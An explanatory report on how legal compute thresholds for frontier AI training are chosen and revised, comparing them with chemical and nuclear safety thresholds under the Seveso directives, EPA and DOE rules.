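# Choosing and revising compute thresholds for regulating frontier AI training

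## What is a compute threshold, and why does the law use one?

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on how many arithmetic operations computers performed to train an AI model. Developers whose models exceed the cutoff have duties beyond those that apply to every developer, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act uses a cutoff of 10^25 operations, and American state laws use 10^26.

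Legislators used cutoffs of this kind long before AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Two of its examples come from labour law and banking law. The Fair Labor Standards Act spares small firms a burden by exempting American businesses with less than 500,000 dollars in annual gross revenue from record-keeping duties. American banks with 250 billion dollars or more in assets count as "systemically important" and get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, which lets its limited staff focus on the few banks whose failure would hurt everybody else.

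When a law sets stricter rules for banks with more than 250 billion dollars in assets, it uses assets as a proxy for risk because they are easy to measure. A bank does not suddenly become dangerous when it passes that figure. A proxy lets a regulator sort cases before anyone has studied them, but the regulator will sort some of them wrongly. A threshold is over-inclusive when it catches cases that do not warrant the duty (a huge but conventional, well-capitalised bank) and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do (a smaller bank on which many others depend). Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous cases but also more of the harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the regulator needs a better proxy, which is usually more expensive to measure.

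### A number or a phrase

In theory, instead of setting a compute threshold, a legislature could impose duties on the developer of any "dangerous model" and leave a regulator or a court to decide which models those are. Lawyers call a phrase like that a standard, and they call a cutoff fixed in advance a rule. In road law, a limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Someone driving at 95 on an empty road in good light breaks the rule but endangers no one, while someone driving at 80 in thick fog is dangerous but obeys it. The standard gives the right result for both drivers, but only if someone is willing to argue each case afterwards.

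The choice between a rule and a standard is partly a choice about who works out what the law requires, and when. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) points out that rules typically cost more to create than standards but less to interpret and apply. Whoever writes a rule has to work out beforehand where the line should be. Under a standard, each person has to guess what the wording requires, and an adjudicator decides after the conduct is over. Kaplow adds that when people can easily tell whether a rule covers what they are about to do, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is settled only after they act.

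If a statute regulated "dangerous models", a developer planning a training run would have to predict what the finished model will be able to do, and then whether a court would call it dangerous. Developers often cannot make the first prediction until they have a model to test. If the statute sets a compute threshold instead, the developer can quickly calculate from the training plan whether the model will exceed it.

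A compute threshold saves work mostly on the models below it. Developers release a great many small models, and each developer can tell from the number, without a lawyer or an inspector, that the extra duties do not apply. The threshold saves less work on the most advanced models, which are so few that a regulator could judge them one at a time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international AI institutions, put the number of companies capable of training runs at that level at "only a few", each making one or two runs a year.

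Legislators who set a compute threshold must still decide what is dangerous, and they must do so in advance, when they know least. Making that decision is the main work of creating a rule. Kaplow separates a law's simplicity from whether its content is set before or after people act, so a rule can be complex. For example, a statute could list a dozen test scores and the combinations of them that trigger a duty, and it would still be a rule. A compute threshold is about as simple as a rule can be, which makes it easy to apply but also causes many of its errors.

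### What the number counts

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's computers feed it text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, compare its predictions with the text, and adjust the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for numbers with a fractional part.

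A count of operations differs from a speed as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, but the two are easy to confuse because engineers rate chips in operations per second and the abbreviations look alike. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second for the relevant type of arithmetic. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or one running for about a thousand years.

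Raising the exponent by one multiplies the threshold by ten, so a threshold of 10^26 allows ten times as much training compute as one of 10^25 before any duty begins.

For most language models anyone can estimate training compute from two facts:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula is approximate, but researchers use it routinely. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it the standard approximation.

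Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model from 2024 whose developer published both facts, makes a good test. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, which is nearly four times the European cutoff and less than two-fifths of the American one.

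The table compares it with other models. The figures for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for Qwen3-8B from *ÜberWeb*.

| Model (developer) | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
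| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Size alone is a poor guide to a model's place in the last column. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, yet the two took almost the same compute to train, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text. Qwen3-8B is about a twentieth the size of GPT-3 but took more than five times as much compute.

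For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, N in the formula is the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. That gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

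### Why legislators settled on compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, using the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to budget for chips. This timing matters because some precautions help only if taken that early. Protection against theft, for example, should be in place during the training run.

Cost also rises roughly in proportion to compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final training run and assuming a rather favourable rate. A compute threshold therefore also selects developers by how much they can spend. It mostly exempts university laboratories and small firms without the statute having to mention them, though it does so less reliably as computation gets cheaper.

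Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run used. A company that rents out data-centre capacity knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can confirm this to a regulator without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Testing what a model can do may require much closer access to it.

Compute thresholds rely on a connection between training compute and danger. Researchers have observed that more training compute has tended to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, and they call such regularities scaling laws. Lower loss has in turn tended to bring greater capability. A more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to depend on it. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but they also note that it is hard to game. A developer that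 cuts training compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower its score on a particular test while losing very little capability.

Other measures track danger more closely than compute does, but they are harder to use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute thresholds with capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, and with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk thresholds work in aviation. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of the risk from AI are still far too unreliable for this approach. They consider capabilities easier to evaluate than risk, and a better guide to risk than compute is. However,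 a capability test can be run only on an existing model, so developers cannot use one at the planning stage to find out which duties will apply.

Both papers recommend compute as an easy initial filter for picking out the models worth examining. Heim and Koessler add that a cruder proxy should trigger lighter duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. On this view, crossing the threshold should require notifying the regulator, evaluating the model and perhaps taking a few precautions that the developer can drop later if they prove unnecessary. The choice of lasting safeguards should then depend on the results of the evaluation.

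This modest claim for compute seems sound, but researchers disagree about whether the proxy is good enough even for this. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some defend compute thresholds, some reject them and some would accept them only alongside other measures. The filter also covers only training. Inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model, can add to what the model achieves, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing compute-threshold regime that attaches a duty to it.

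### Triggers and ceilings

The thresholds in the European and American laws are triggers, meaning that a developer may cross them but takes on duties by doing so. Ceilings, which no developer may cross, so far exist only in proposals, mostly for international agreements.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight such proposals and found that four name a figure. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. Three of the four also set a lower trigger. The proposal with the 10^24 ceiling would start monitoring at 10^22, and the two with 10^27 ceilings would require a licence from 10^25. So 10^25 is the threshold for a ban in one proposal and for licensing in two others, while in European law it brings a duty to notify and test. The terms are also used loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper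 by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, calls 10^25 "an initial ceiling" in a sentence where crossing it leads to higher scrutiny. That describes a trigger, but Koopmanschap and Barten list the figure as a prohibition.

An over-inclusive ceiling does more harm than an over-inclusive trigger, because a trigger only makes the developer of a harmless model spend money on tests and paperwork, while a ceiling stops anyone from building the model at all. By the principle that stricter duties call for higher thresholds, ceilings ought to sit well above triggers. The two proposals at 10^27 follow that pattern, but the one at 10^24 is so low that Llama 3 405B, which Meta released to the public in 2024, took 38 times as much compute. The 10^24 proposal is meant to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and someone who fears an irreversible disaster will accept many false alarms to avoid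 a single miss.

Whoever sets either kind of threshold must also decide which models it should cover as AI improves. Under a fixed-capability aim, the law should cover every model that can do a given dangerous thing, however many there are. Koopmanschap and Barten reason this way when they argue that the threshold must fall over time because better methods reduce the compute that dangerous abilities require. Under a frontier-tracking aim, the law should cover only the most advanced models at any given time, which is why *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a threshold "intended to rise over time".

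## How do chemical and nuclear safety rules decide how much is too much?

Chemical plants and nuclear laboratories have had legal thresholds for decades, measured in tonnes, pounds or curies instead of operations. A leak from one cylinder of chlorine, a poisonous gas that waterworks use as a disinfectant, may injure a few workers, while a leak from a rail tank car may kill people several streets away. The danger grows gradually between those quantities, so lawmakers have to choose where to set the threshold. They must decide which accident to guard against, estimate how much harm a given quantity would do in that accident, and decide how much harm justifies a legal duty. Science helps with the estimate, but the two decisions are matters of judgment.

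### Two tiers and a sum

In 1976 a chemical plant at Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud of dioxin. The European Community adopted a directive on such accidents in 1982. Its current successor, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), commonly known as Seveso III, applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above certain tonnages, called qualifying quantities.

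Most substances have two thresholds. A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, where the operator must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. A site with 25 tonnes or more is in the upper tier, where the operator must also write a safety report and an emergency plan. With two tiers, legislators could set the first threshold fairly low without imposing the most expensive duties on every operator that reaches it.

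The directive has one list of hazard classes and another of named substances. For example, any substance that gives off toxic gas on contact with water has qualifying quantities of 50 and 200 tonnes, so a newly invented chemical of that kind comes under the law without an amendment. If a substance belongs to a class but also appears by name, the figures for the name apply. These are some of the named entries:

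| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Bromine | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Arsenic pentoxide | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ammonium nitrate, fertiliser that can keep decomposing by itself | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Ammonium nitrate, fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Ammonium nitrate, technical grade | 350 | 2,500 | 7.1 |
| Ammonium nitrate, off-specification material | 10 | 50 | 5 |

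Ammonium nitrate has four entries because its danger depends heavily on its purity and on what it is mixed with. The lower-tier threshold for the least dangerous form is 500 times the threshold for the most dangerous. Mass alone would be a very poor proxy for danger, so legislators first sorted the material into kinds and then set thresholds for each.

If operators had to compare each substance only with its own limit, a site could hold a dozen poisons, each just below its limit, and escape the law. The directive therefore has a summation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance (q) by its qualifying quantity (Q) and adds up the results:

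q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

If the sum is 1 or more, the law covers the site. Take a plant with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 9 tonnes of bromine, both of which are poisonous to breathe. Neither reaches its lower-tier limit, but the sum does:

6/10 + 9/20 = 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05

The plant is therefore in the lower tier. For the upper tier the sum is 6/25 + 9/100 = 0.33, so the heavier duties do not apply. If the operator expanded to 20 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of bromine, the upper-tier sum would be 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 and the plant would move up, even though neither chemical would reach its own upper-tier limit. Operators do the sum separately for health, fire and explosion, and environmental hazards, because toxic substances and fuels cause different kinds of harm.

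Under the summation rule, the qualifying quantities determine how much of one substance counts as much as a given amount of another. At the lower tier, 2 tonnes of bromine count as much as 1 tonne of chlorine, and at the upper tier it takes 4. If legislators had calculated both tiers from one formula for the harm a toxic cloud does, the ratio would probably be roughly the same in each. The directive contains no such formula and does not explain its tonnages. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2010)781* (2010) shows that the European Commission had proposed the same figures for chlorine, bromine and ammonium nitrate two years earlier, so the negotiations over the directive did not change them. The round numbers and the uneven ratios in the last column suggest that experts settled the figures substance by substance, though this is an inference from the numbers.

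Regulators can put a tonnage to new uses even if no derivation for it has been published. The European Union also requires the Commission to be notified of any fire, explosion or accidental discharge involving at least 5 per cent of a substance's upper-tier quantity. For chlorine, the upper-tier quantity is 25 tonnes, so the notification threshold is 1.25 tonnes. Changing the 25-tonne figure would therefore also change which chlorine accidents must be reported.

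### Ranking chemicals against one another

In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people living near the plant, and in 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to prevent accidents of that kind. It ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list at least 100 substances, including 16 that Congress named, and to set a threshold for each one and give its reasons. Facilities holding more than the threshold amount of a substance would have to assess their hazards, run a prevention programme and plan for emergencies, under what became the Risk Management Program. EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) covered 77 toxic substances, 63 flammable ones and a class of explosives.

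Before setting quantities, EPA had to decide which toxic substances to list. It started from 360 chemicals on an older list of "extremely hazardous substances" and looked for those in commercial production that evaporate readily enough to drift off a site. This required a cutoff for vapour pressure, a measure of how easily a liquid evaporates. In 1993 EPA proposed 0.5 millimetres of mercury, about the value for toluene diisocyanate, one of the 16 substances Congress had named. Commenters replied that Congress had named it because of its accident record, so its vapour pressure was not a sound basis for the cutoff. Several suggested 20 millimetres, close to the value for water, but gave no reason for that figure.

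EPA then compared how fast different chemicals evaporate from a large spill and set the cutoff at 10 millimetres. It reasoned that below this level a plant's staff could usually respond before much of the spill evaporated. The change removed 18 chemicals from the proposed list. EPA had a good reason to raise the cutoff, but its explanation doesn't justify choosing 10 over, say, 8 or 12.

EPA set the threshold quantities by giving each toxic substance a score that combined how poisonous it is with how readily it becomes airborne. Substances with similar scores got the same threshold, and the most dangerous got the lowest. The final rule has seven threshold levels: 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pounds, or about 230 kilograms to 9 tonnes.

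A score of this kind ranks chemicals but does not set a threshold quantity for any of them. To turn the ranking into quantities, EPA had to fix the two ends of the scale, and it based both on industrial practice. The bottom step, 500 pounds, represents a drum-sized container, and the top step, 20,000 pounds, represents the quantities that companies typically handle. EPA had proposed a top step of 10,000 pounds, and doubling it raised the thresholds for most of the toxic substances on the list, even though their toxicity had not changed.

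EPA made that change after complaints about a second federal list. Two years earlier, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had set thresholds to protect employees in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). EPA's proposed thresholds were lower than OSHA's for 15 substances. Commenters found this backwards, because workers close to a leaking tank are generally in more immediate danger than the neighbours. EPA declined to copy OSHA's thresholds because Congress had required it, but not OSHA, to consider specified factors. It kept its ranking of the substances and widened the range of thresholds.

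After the stretch, only methyl chloride had a lower threshold under EPA's rule than under OSHA's. The ranking for toxic substances would have put it at 20,000 pounds, but because methyl chloride is also flammable, EPA gave it the 10,000-pound threshold for flammables, which was below OSHA's 15,000. So EPA could defend its method as consistent and still meet most of the objections to its numbers.

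Some commenters proposed a different method for choosing substances, a "Substance Hazard Index" equal to the ratio of a chemical's vapour pressure to its toxicity, with a cutoff of 1,000 for listing. They offered no technical basis for the cutoff, but applying it to EPA's proposed substances would have produced a list much closer to OSHA's. EPA rejected the index as a way of choosing substances, partly because a very volatile chemical could score highly without being especially toxic.

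EPA also considered tying each quantity directly to an injury, by calculating how much vapour would bring the air 100 metres away up to the concentration that American health officials class as immediately dangerous to life and health. Commenters generally did not support this option, and EPA did not adopt it. Another option was to reuse the quantities from a 1986 law on local emergency planning. EPA thought those were too low for its purpose, because they only prompt communities to consider a hazard, whereas the new thresholds would require companies to do detailed prevention work.

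EPA's threshold for a chemical is the same whether the tank is in a desert or beside a school. Commenters asked EPA to adjust the thresholds for population density, safety devices and how a company uses the chemical. EPA agreed that all of these affect the danger but saw no workable way to adjust for them nationwide, especially for chemicals such as chlorine and ammonia that have so many uses. It left local circumstances to the prevention requirements, which apply once a site is over the threshold.

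EPA warned that quantities below the threshold are not necessarily safe. It pointed to a general duty in the same Act that requires owners of extremely hazardous substances to prevent accidents regardless of quantity.

### One figure for everything that burns

EPA set the same threshold of 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) for all 63 flammable substances. It is very unlikely that a separate calculation for each substance would have produced the same round number every time. EPA based the threshold on the danger of a vapour cloud explosion, in which escaped gas mixes with air and then ignites. It said that accident reports and modelling both supported the view that more than 10,000 pounds could endanger people outside the facility. Commenters objected that methane is so light that it deserves different treatment, but EPA kept the same threshold for every substance.

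OSHA had already used a threshold of 10,000 pounds for flammable liquids and gases, as its *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002) sets out. OSHA covers a broader range of flammable liquids than EPA does, but exempts those kept in unpressurised tanks below their boiling point. EPA listed only gases and very volatile liquids, and saw no reason to exempt any of them because of how a company stores them.

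EPA based its threshold for explosives on a specific harm. It chose 5,000 pounds because a detonation of that size can produce a pressure wave of 3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres, which could kill people beyond the fence. Under the usual scaling law for blasts, the distance at which a given pressure occurs grows with the cube root of the mass. Protecting people at 50 metres instead of 100 would therefore divide the threshold by eight, to 625 pounds, and protecting them only from 200 metres outward would multiply it by eight, to 40,000 pounds.

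More than 100 commenters, mostly distributors and users of explosives, opposed listing explosives at all. They argued that other agencies already regulated explosives adequately and that the existing table of safe storage distances assumed a pressure lower than 3 pounds per square inch, which made it more protective. EPA kept its threshold in 1994, but its *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention; Amendments* (1998) removed explosives from the list.

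### Working backwards from a radiation dose

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used the same approach for hundreds of radioactive substances. The method dates from 1992. The calculations below follow DOE's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018). DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy has had its own edition since 2025.

The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into three hazard categories. Category 1 is mainly for reactors of 20 megawatts or more, so it does not depend on the quantity of material held. Category 2 starts at the quantity that, if released in an accident, would give a person just under 300 metres away a radiation dose of 1 rem, about what an average American receives from natural and medical sources in under two years. Category 3 starts at the quantity that would give a person 30 metres away 10 rem.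 Facilities below Category 3 do not have to prepare a formal safety basis.

To find a Category 2 threshold, DOE follows the material from the building to the person's lungs. Only some of it becomes airborne, the wind dilutes that part, and the person inhales a little of what arrives. Leaving out a small term for radiation from the passing cloud, the calculation is:

Q = D / (R × X × B × K)

Q is the threshold, in becquerels (one becquerel is one atom decaying per second). D is the dose, 0.01 sieverts (1 rem). R is the fraction of the material that an accident puts into the air. X describes dilution by the wind, and DOE sets it at 10⁻⁴ seconds per cubic metre. B is the breathing rate, 3.33 × 10⁻⁴ cubic metres per second, and K is the dose from inhaling one becquerel.

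For cobalt-60, which hospitals have used in radiotherapy, K is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ sieverts. DOE assumes that an accident puts a thousandth of a solid like this into the air:

Q = 0.01 / (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 3.33 × 10⁻⁴ × 3.1 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁵ becquerels

That is about 262,000 curies, at 37 billion becquerels per curie. DOE's published threshold is 258,000 curies, or 228 grams. The term for the passing cloud accounts for the difference.

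Since the terms in the denominator multiply one another, an error in any of them changes the threshold by the same factor. The release fraction is the most uncertain term because it depends on the form of the material. DOE gives the example of phosphorus-32, whose Category 3 threshold is about 12 curies if half the material is assumed to get into the air. If the material is a solid or is held in water, a release fraction of one hundredth may be more appropriate. That would raise the threshold fiftyfold, to 600 curies, unless another route of exposure gives a lower figure.

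DOE deals with this uncertainty by categorising facilities in two stages. First, managers compare the largest stock a facility will hold with the standard thresholds, without detailed analysis. They add up ratios for different substances, as operators do under the Seveso directive. If the result puts the facility in Category 2 or 3, its managers may then do a fuller analysis and argue for a different release fraction, but DOE must approve any reduction below Category 3. Managers may count buildings separately at the first stage only if the buildings are physically separate, share no ventilation or process piping, and could not set fire to one another. Without this rule, an operator could avoid a threshold by dividing a stock between two rooms.

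DOE adapted its distance and weather assumptions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian users of radioactive material. To calculate the quantities at which its licensees need emergency plans, the NRC had assumed a dose of 1 rem at 100 metres in very stable air, with a wind of 1 metre per second. DOE increased the distance to nearly 300 metres and the wind to 4.5 metres per second. Its main reason was that most of its Category 2 facilities stand much more than 100 metres from the site boundary, while many NRC licensees have neighbours within that distance. It also considered the NRC's weather assumptions too pessimistic for its own purposes and the dispersion models less accurate so close to a building. These reasons are sensible, but each change dilutes the cloud and so raises the threshold. The agencies set different thresholds for the same material because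 they make different assumptions about who will be nearby.

DOE set its Category 3 thresholds using a model that EPA had built to decide which radioactive spills companies must report. EPA had calculated the release that would give someone half a rem by each of five routes: breathing the material, eating contaminated vegetables, drinking contaminated water, standing near the source, or standing in a cloud of radioactive gas. DOE took the lowest result for each substance and multiplied it by 20 to raise the dose from half a rem to 10. For cobalt-60, the lowest result comes from standing 30 metres from the source for 24 hours, and the threshold is 290 curies, about 1/900 of the Category 2 threshold. Category 3 allows ten times the dose that Category 2 does, but its thresholds are far lower because the person is much closer. In DOE's two models, the airborne material is 720 times as concentrated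 at 30 metres as at 300.

Borrowing the model meant adopting its assumptions. For phosphorus-32, the lowest result comes from food and assumes that a person eats vegetables from a contaminated crop for 60 days. That makes sense for a spill on farmland, but it is an odd basis for a category that covers only local consequences and uses a dose limit DOE took from guidance on protecting workers.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1027-92* (1992), the department settled on the dose limit of 10 rem at a meeting of senior nuclear managers on 26 October 1992, less than two months before it issued the standard. The managers took the figure from EPA guidance on workers who re-enter a facility after an accident. If they had chosen 5 rem, the ordinary annual limit for American radiation workers, every calculated Category 3 threshold would have been half as high. For tritium, a radioactive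 form of hydrogen, the 1992 edition lowered the threshold from its calculated value to 1,000 curies, as a departmental task force had recommended.

Uranium-233, uranium-235 and plutonium-239 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but only if enough of the material is together in the right conditions. DOE uses limits of 500, 700 and 450 grams respectively for material mixed with water, and a facility above any of them goes into Category 2 unless its managers can show that a chain reaction is impossible there. These are the only limits in these rules below which the accident cannot happen. A tank with 9.9 tonnes of chlorine, by contrast, is about as dangerous as one with 10.

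## What has made hazardous-industry thresholds change, and what has kept them fixed?

In 1982, a chemical plant in the European Community had to give the authorities a detailed account of its hazards if it held at least 50 tonnes of chlorine. Legislators halved that threshold in 1987, and it has stayed at 25 tonnes for almost 40 years, through two complete rewrites of the law. Many thresholds in chemical and nuclear safety have a similar history, with one or two abrupt changes followed by decades without any. Accidents prompted most of the changes, but legislators also changed some quantities by enormous factors while reorganising their lists, and some industries won exemptions.

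### From Bhopal to a new number

The first Seveso directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), listed 178 substances and groups of substances for industrial plants. It also required the lists to be reviewed by 8 January 1986, so legislators expected from the start that some figures would need correcting. The Commission proposed revisions in November 1985, less than a year after the Bhopal disaster, and the Council adopted them 14 months after the review deadline.

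The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/216/EEC* (1987) cut the threshold for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, from 1 tonne to 150 kilograms. It also cut the threshold for phosgene, a poison gas used to make methyl isocyanate, from 20 tonnes to 750 kilograms. The preamble cites the scheduled review and doesn't mention Bhopal, though the choice of chemicals strongly suggests a connection. About 40 tonnes of gas escaped at Bhopal, so the old threshold would already have covered a similar plant. The new one extended the duties to much smaller stocks.

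Although some thresholds fell, the one for nickel and cobalt powders rose from 100 kilograms to 1 tonne, and the entries now covered only certain compounds. Companies newly covered by the law had five years to submit their full information, until 1992, more than seven years after Bhopal.

On 1 November 1986 a fire broke out at a warehouse near Basel belonging to the chemical company Sandoz, and the water used to fight it washed pesticides into the Rhine. About three weeks later the Council of the European Communities asked the Commission to review the rules. The first directive had only nine entries for storage away from a plant, so a warehouse full of mixed pesticides could easily fall outside it. *Council Directive 88/610/EEC* (1988) expanded the storage list to 28 named entries and added hazard classes such as "very toxic", with operators required to add up their stocks within each class.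 It also lowered some quantities sharply. The upper storage threshold for acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid used to make plastics, fell from 5,000 tonnes to 200.

### Reorganising the list

In 1996 the EU replaced the first Seveso directive with Seveso II, still partly in response to Bhopal. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1994)4* (1994) says that Bhopal had led the Council to ask in 1989 for controls on building near dangerous sites. It also reports that national laws under the old directive gave people different levels of protection.

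Seveso II put most of the named substances into hazard classes. In *Seveso Directive Annex III substances in the Seveso II Directive*, a paper for the Commission's research centre, Smeder compared the old and new thresholds and used national reports up to 1990 to list how many sites had been over the old ones. The table adds the 1982 figures. The quantities are those at which the heavier duties applied to industrial plants.

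| Substance | 1982 (tonnes) | 1987 (tonnes) | 1996 (tonnes) | Sites reported by 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl isocyanate | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 6 |
| Phosgene | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 67 |
| Chlorine | 50 | 25 | 25 | 240 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 12 |
| Bromine | 500 | 500 | 100 | 25 |
| Ammonia | 500 | 500 | 200 | 78 |
| Parathion (insecticide) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 29 |
| Warfarin (rat poison) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 | 7 |

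Seveso II raised the thresholds for dozens of very toxic pesticides, including parathion, from 100 kilograms to 20 tonnes. Parathion's threshold rose because it fell into the "very toxic" class, which had a threshold of 20 tonnes, the same figure the 1988 directive had used for storage. A plant with 1 tonne of parathion and no other dangerous substances had been subject to the heavier duties, but Seveso II did not cover it at all.

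The change had some merit. Between 1988 and 1996, a company with 1 tonne of parathion at a plant had far heavier duties than a company with the same amount in a warehouse, and Seveso II treated them alike. But moving to classes changed the threshold 200-fold for parathion and 2,000-fold for warfarin, much more than Bhopal had changed it for any chemical on the list.

### Three accidents and four grades of fertiliser

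The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/105/EC* (2003), which amended Seveso II, cites the accidents that prompted it. The first was at Baia Mare in Romania, where cyanide from a mine's waste pond polluted the Danube in January 2000. Seveso II exempted mining, so a lower threshold for cyanide would not have helped. Legislators therefore narrowed the exemption so that the directive covered waste ponds containing dangerous substances.

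In May 2000 an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede, the Netherlands, killed 20 people. The directive clarified which fireworks and explosives counted, and the European Commission had also proposed lower threshold quantities for them.

The third accident was at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse in September 2001, when a store of rejected ammonium nitrate exploded and killed about 30 people. The European Commission considered whether this called for an immediate amendment. Unlike the sites at Baia Mare and Enschede, however, the Toulouse plant had already been subject to all of Seveso II's requirements, so the threshold had worked but the safety measures it triggered had failed to prevent the explosion. National ministers still added new entries for ammonium nitrate while negotiating the directive.

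European law had distinguished two grades of ammonium nitrate since 1987, fertiliser grade and technical grade. The amendment kept their thresholds and added two more grades, one for the weakest fertilisers and one for rejected or "off-specification" material. Since then, a company has had duties once it holds 10 tonnes of rejected material, compared with 1,250 tonnes of good fertiliser. The Toulouse plant was already covered, but the accident there showed that rejected material needed its own entry. The directive does not apply to farmers and other users whose fertiliser has deteriorated and is awaiting removal.

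New research also contributed to the 2003 amendment. Two expert groups had reported in April 2000, before the explosions at Enschede and Toulouse. The groups supported listing more carcinogens and setting much lower threshold quantities for substances dangerous to the environment, and legislators accepted both. Member states had until July 2005, nearly four years after Toulouse, to put the amendment into national law.

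Seveso III followed in 2012, this time mainly for an administrative reason. Seveso II had defined its hazard classes by reference to an older EU law on classifying chemicals, so when the EU replaced that law, it also had to rewrite the list of substances. Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* records a European Parliament vote of 593 to 12. Legislators kept all four grades of ammonium nitrate and their quantities.

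### Who is allowed to change the quantities

Seveso III lets the Commission amend some of the directive's annexes by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure. According to Parltrack, the European Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting within two months, or four if they extend the period. But the power covers only Annexes II to VI, which deal with matters such as the contents of a safety report, and the Commission may not use it to make substantial changes to anyone's obligations. The qualifying quantities are in Annex I, so to change the figure of 25 tonnes for chlorine, the Commission has to propose new legislation, and both Parliament and the Council have to pass it.

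The first directive had divided authority in much the same way. A committee of national representatives could update the list of information that companies had to submit about each substance, but only the Council could change the threshold quantities. Politicians may have wanted to keep that decision because changing a threshold brings new companies under the law or releases others from it, whereas changing the contents of a safety report affects companies that already have to write one.

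A regulator with the power to revise a rule quickly may not use it. In March 2017, the Commission reported to Parliament and the Council that it had not yet used even its limited power, having adopted no delegated acts in five years (European Commission, 2017). It had seen no need to, given that the directive had applied in full only since June 2015.

### American lists that hardly move

OSHA's list of highly hazardous chemicals has barely changed since the agency issued it in 1992. Changing it requires a formal rulemaking, in which the agency has to justify each change and answer industry's objections. EPA's 1994 list has changed mainly by losing entries. The first big cut was the removal of explosives in 1998, and the next was one that propane dealers had sought.

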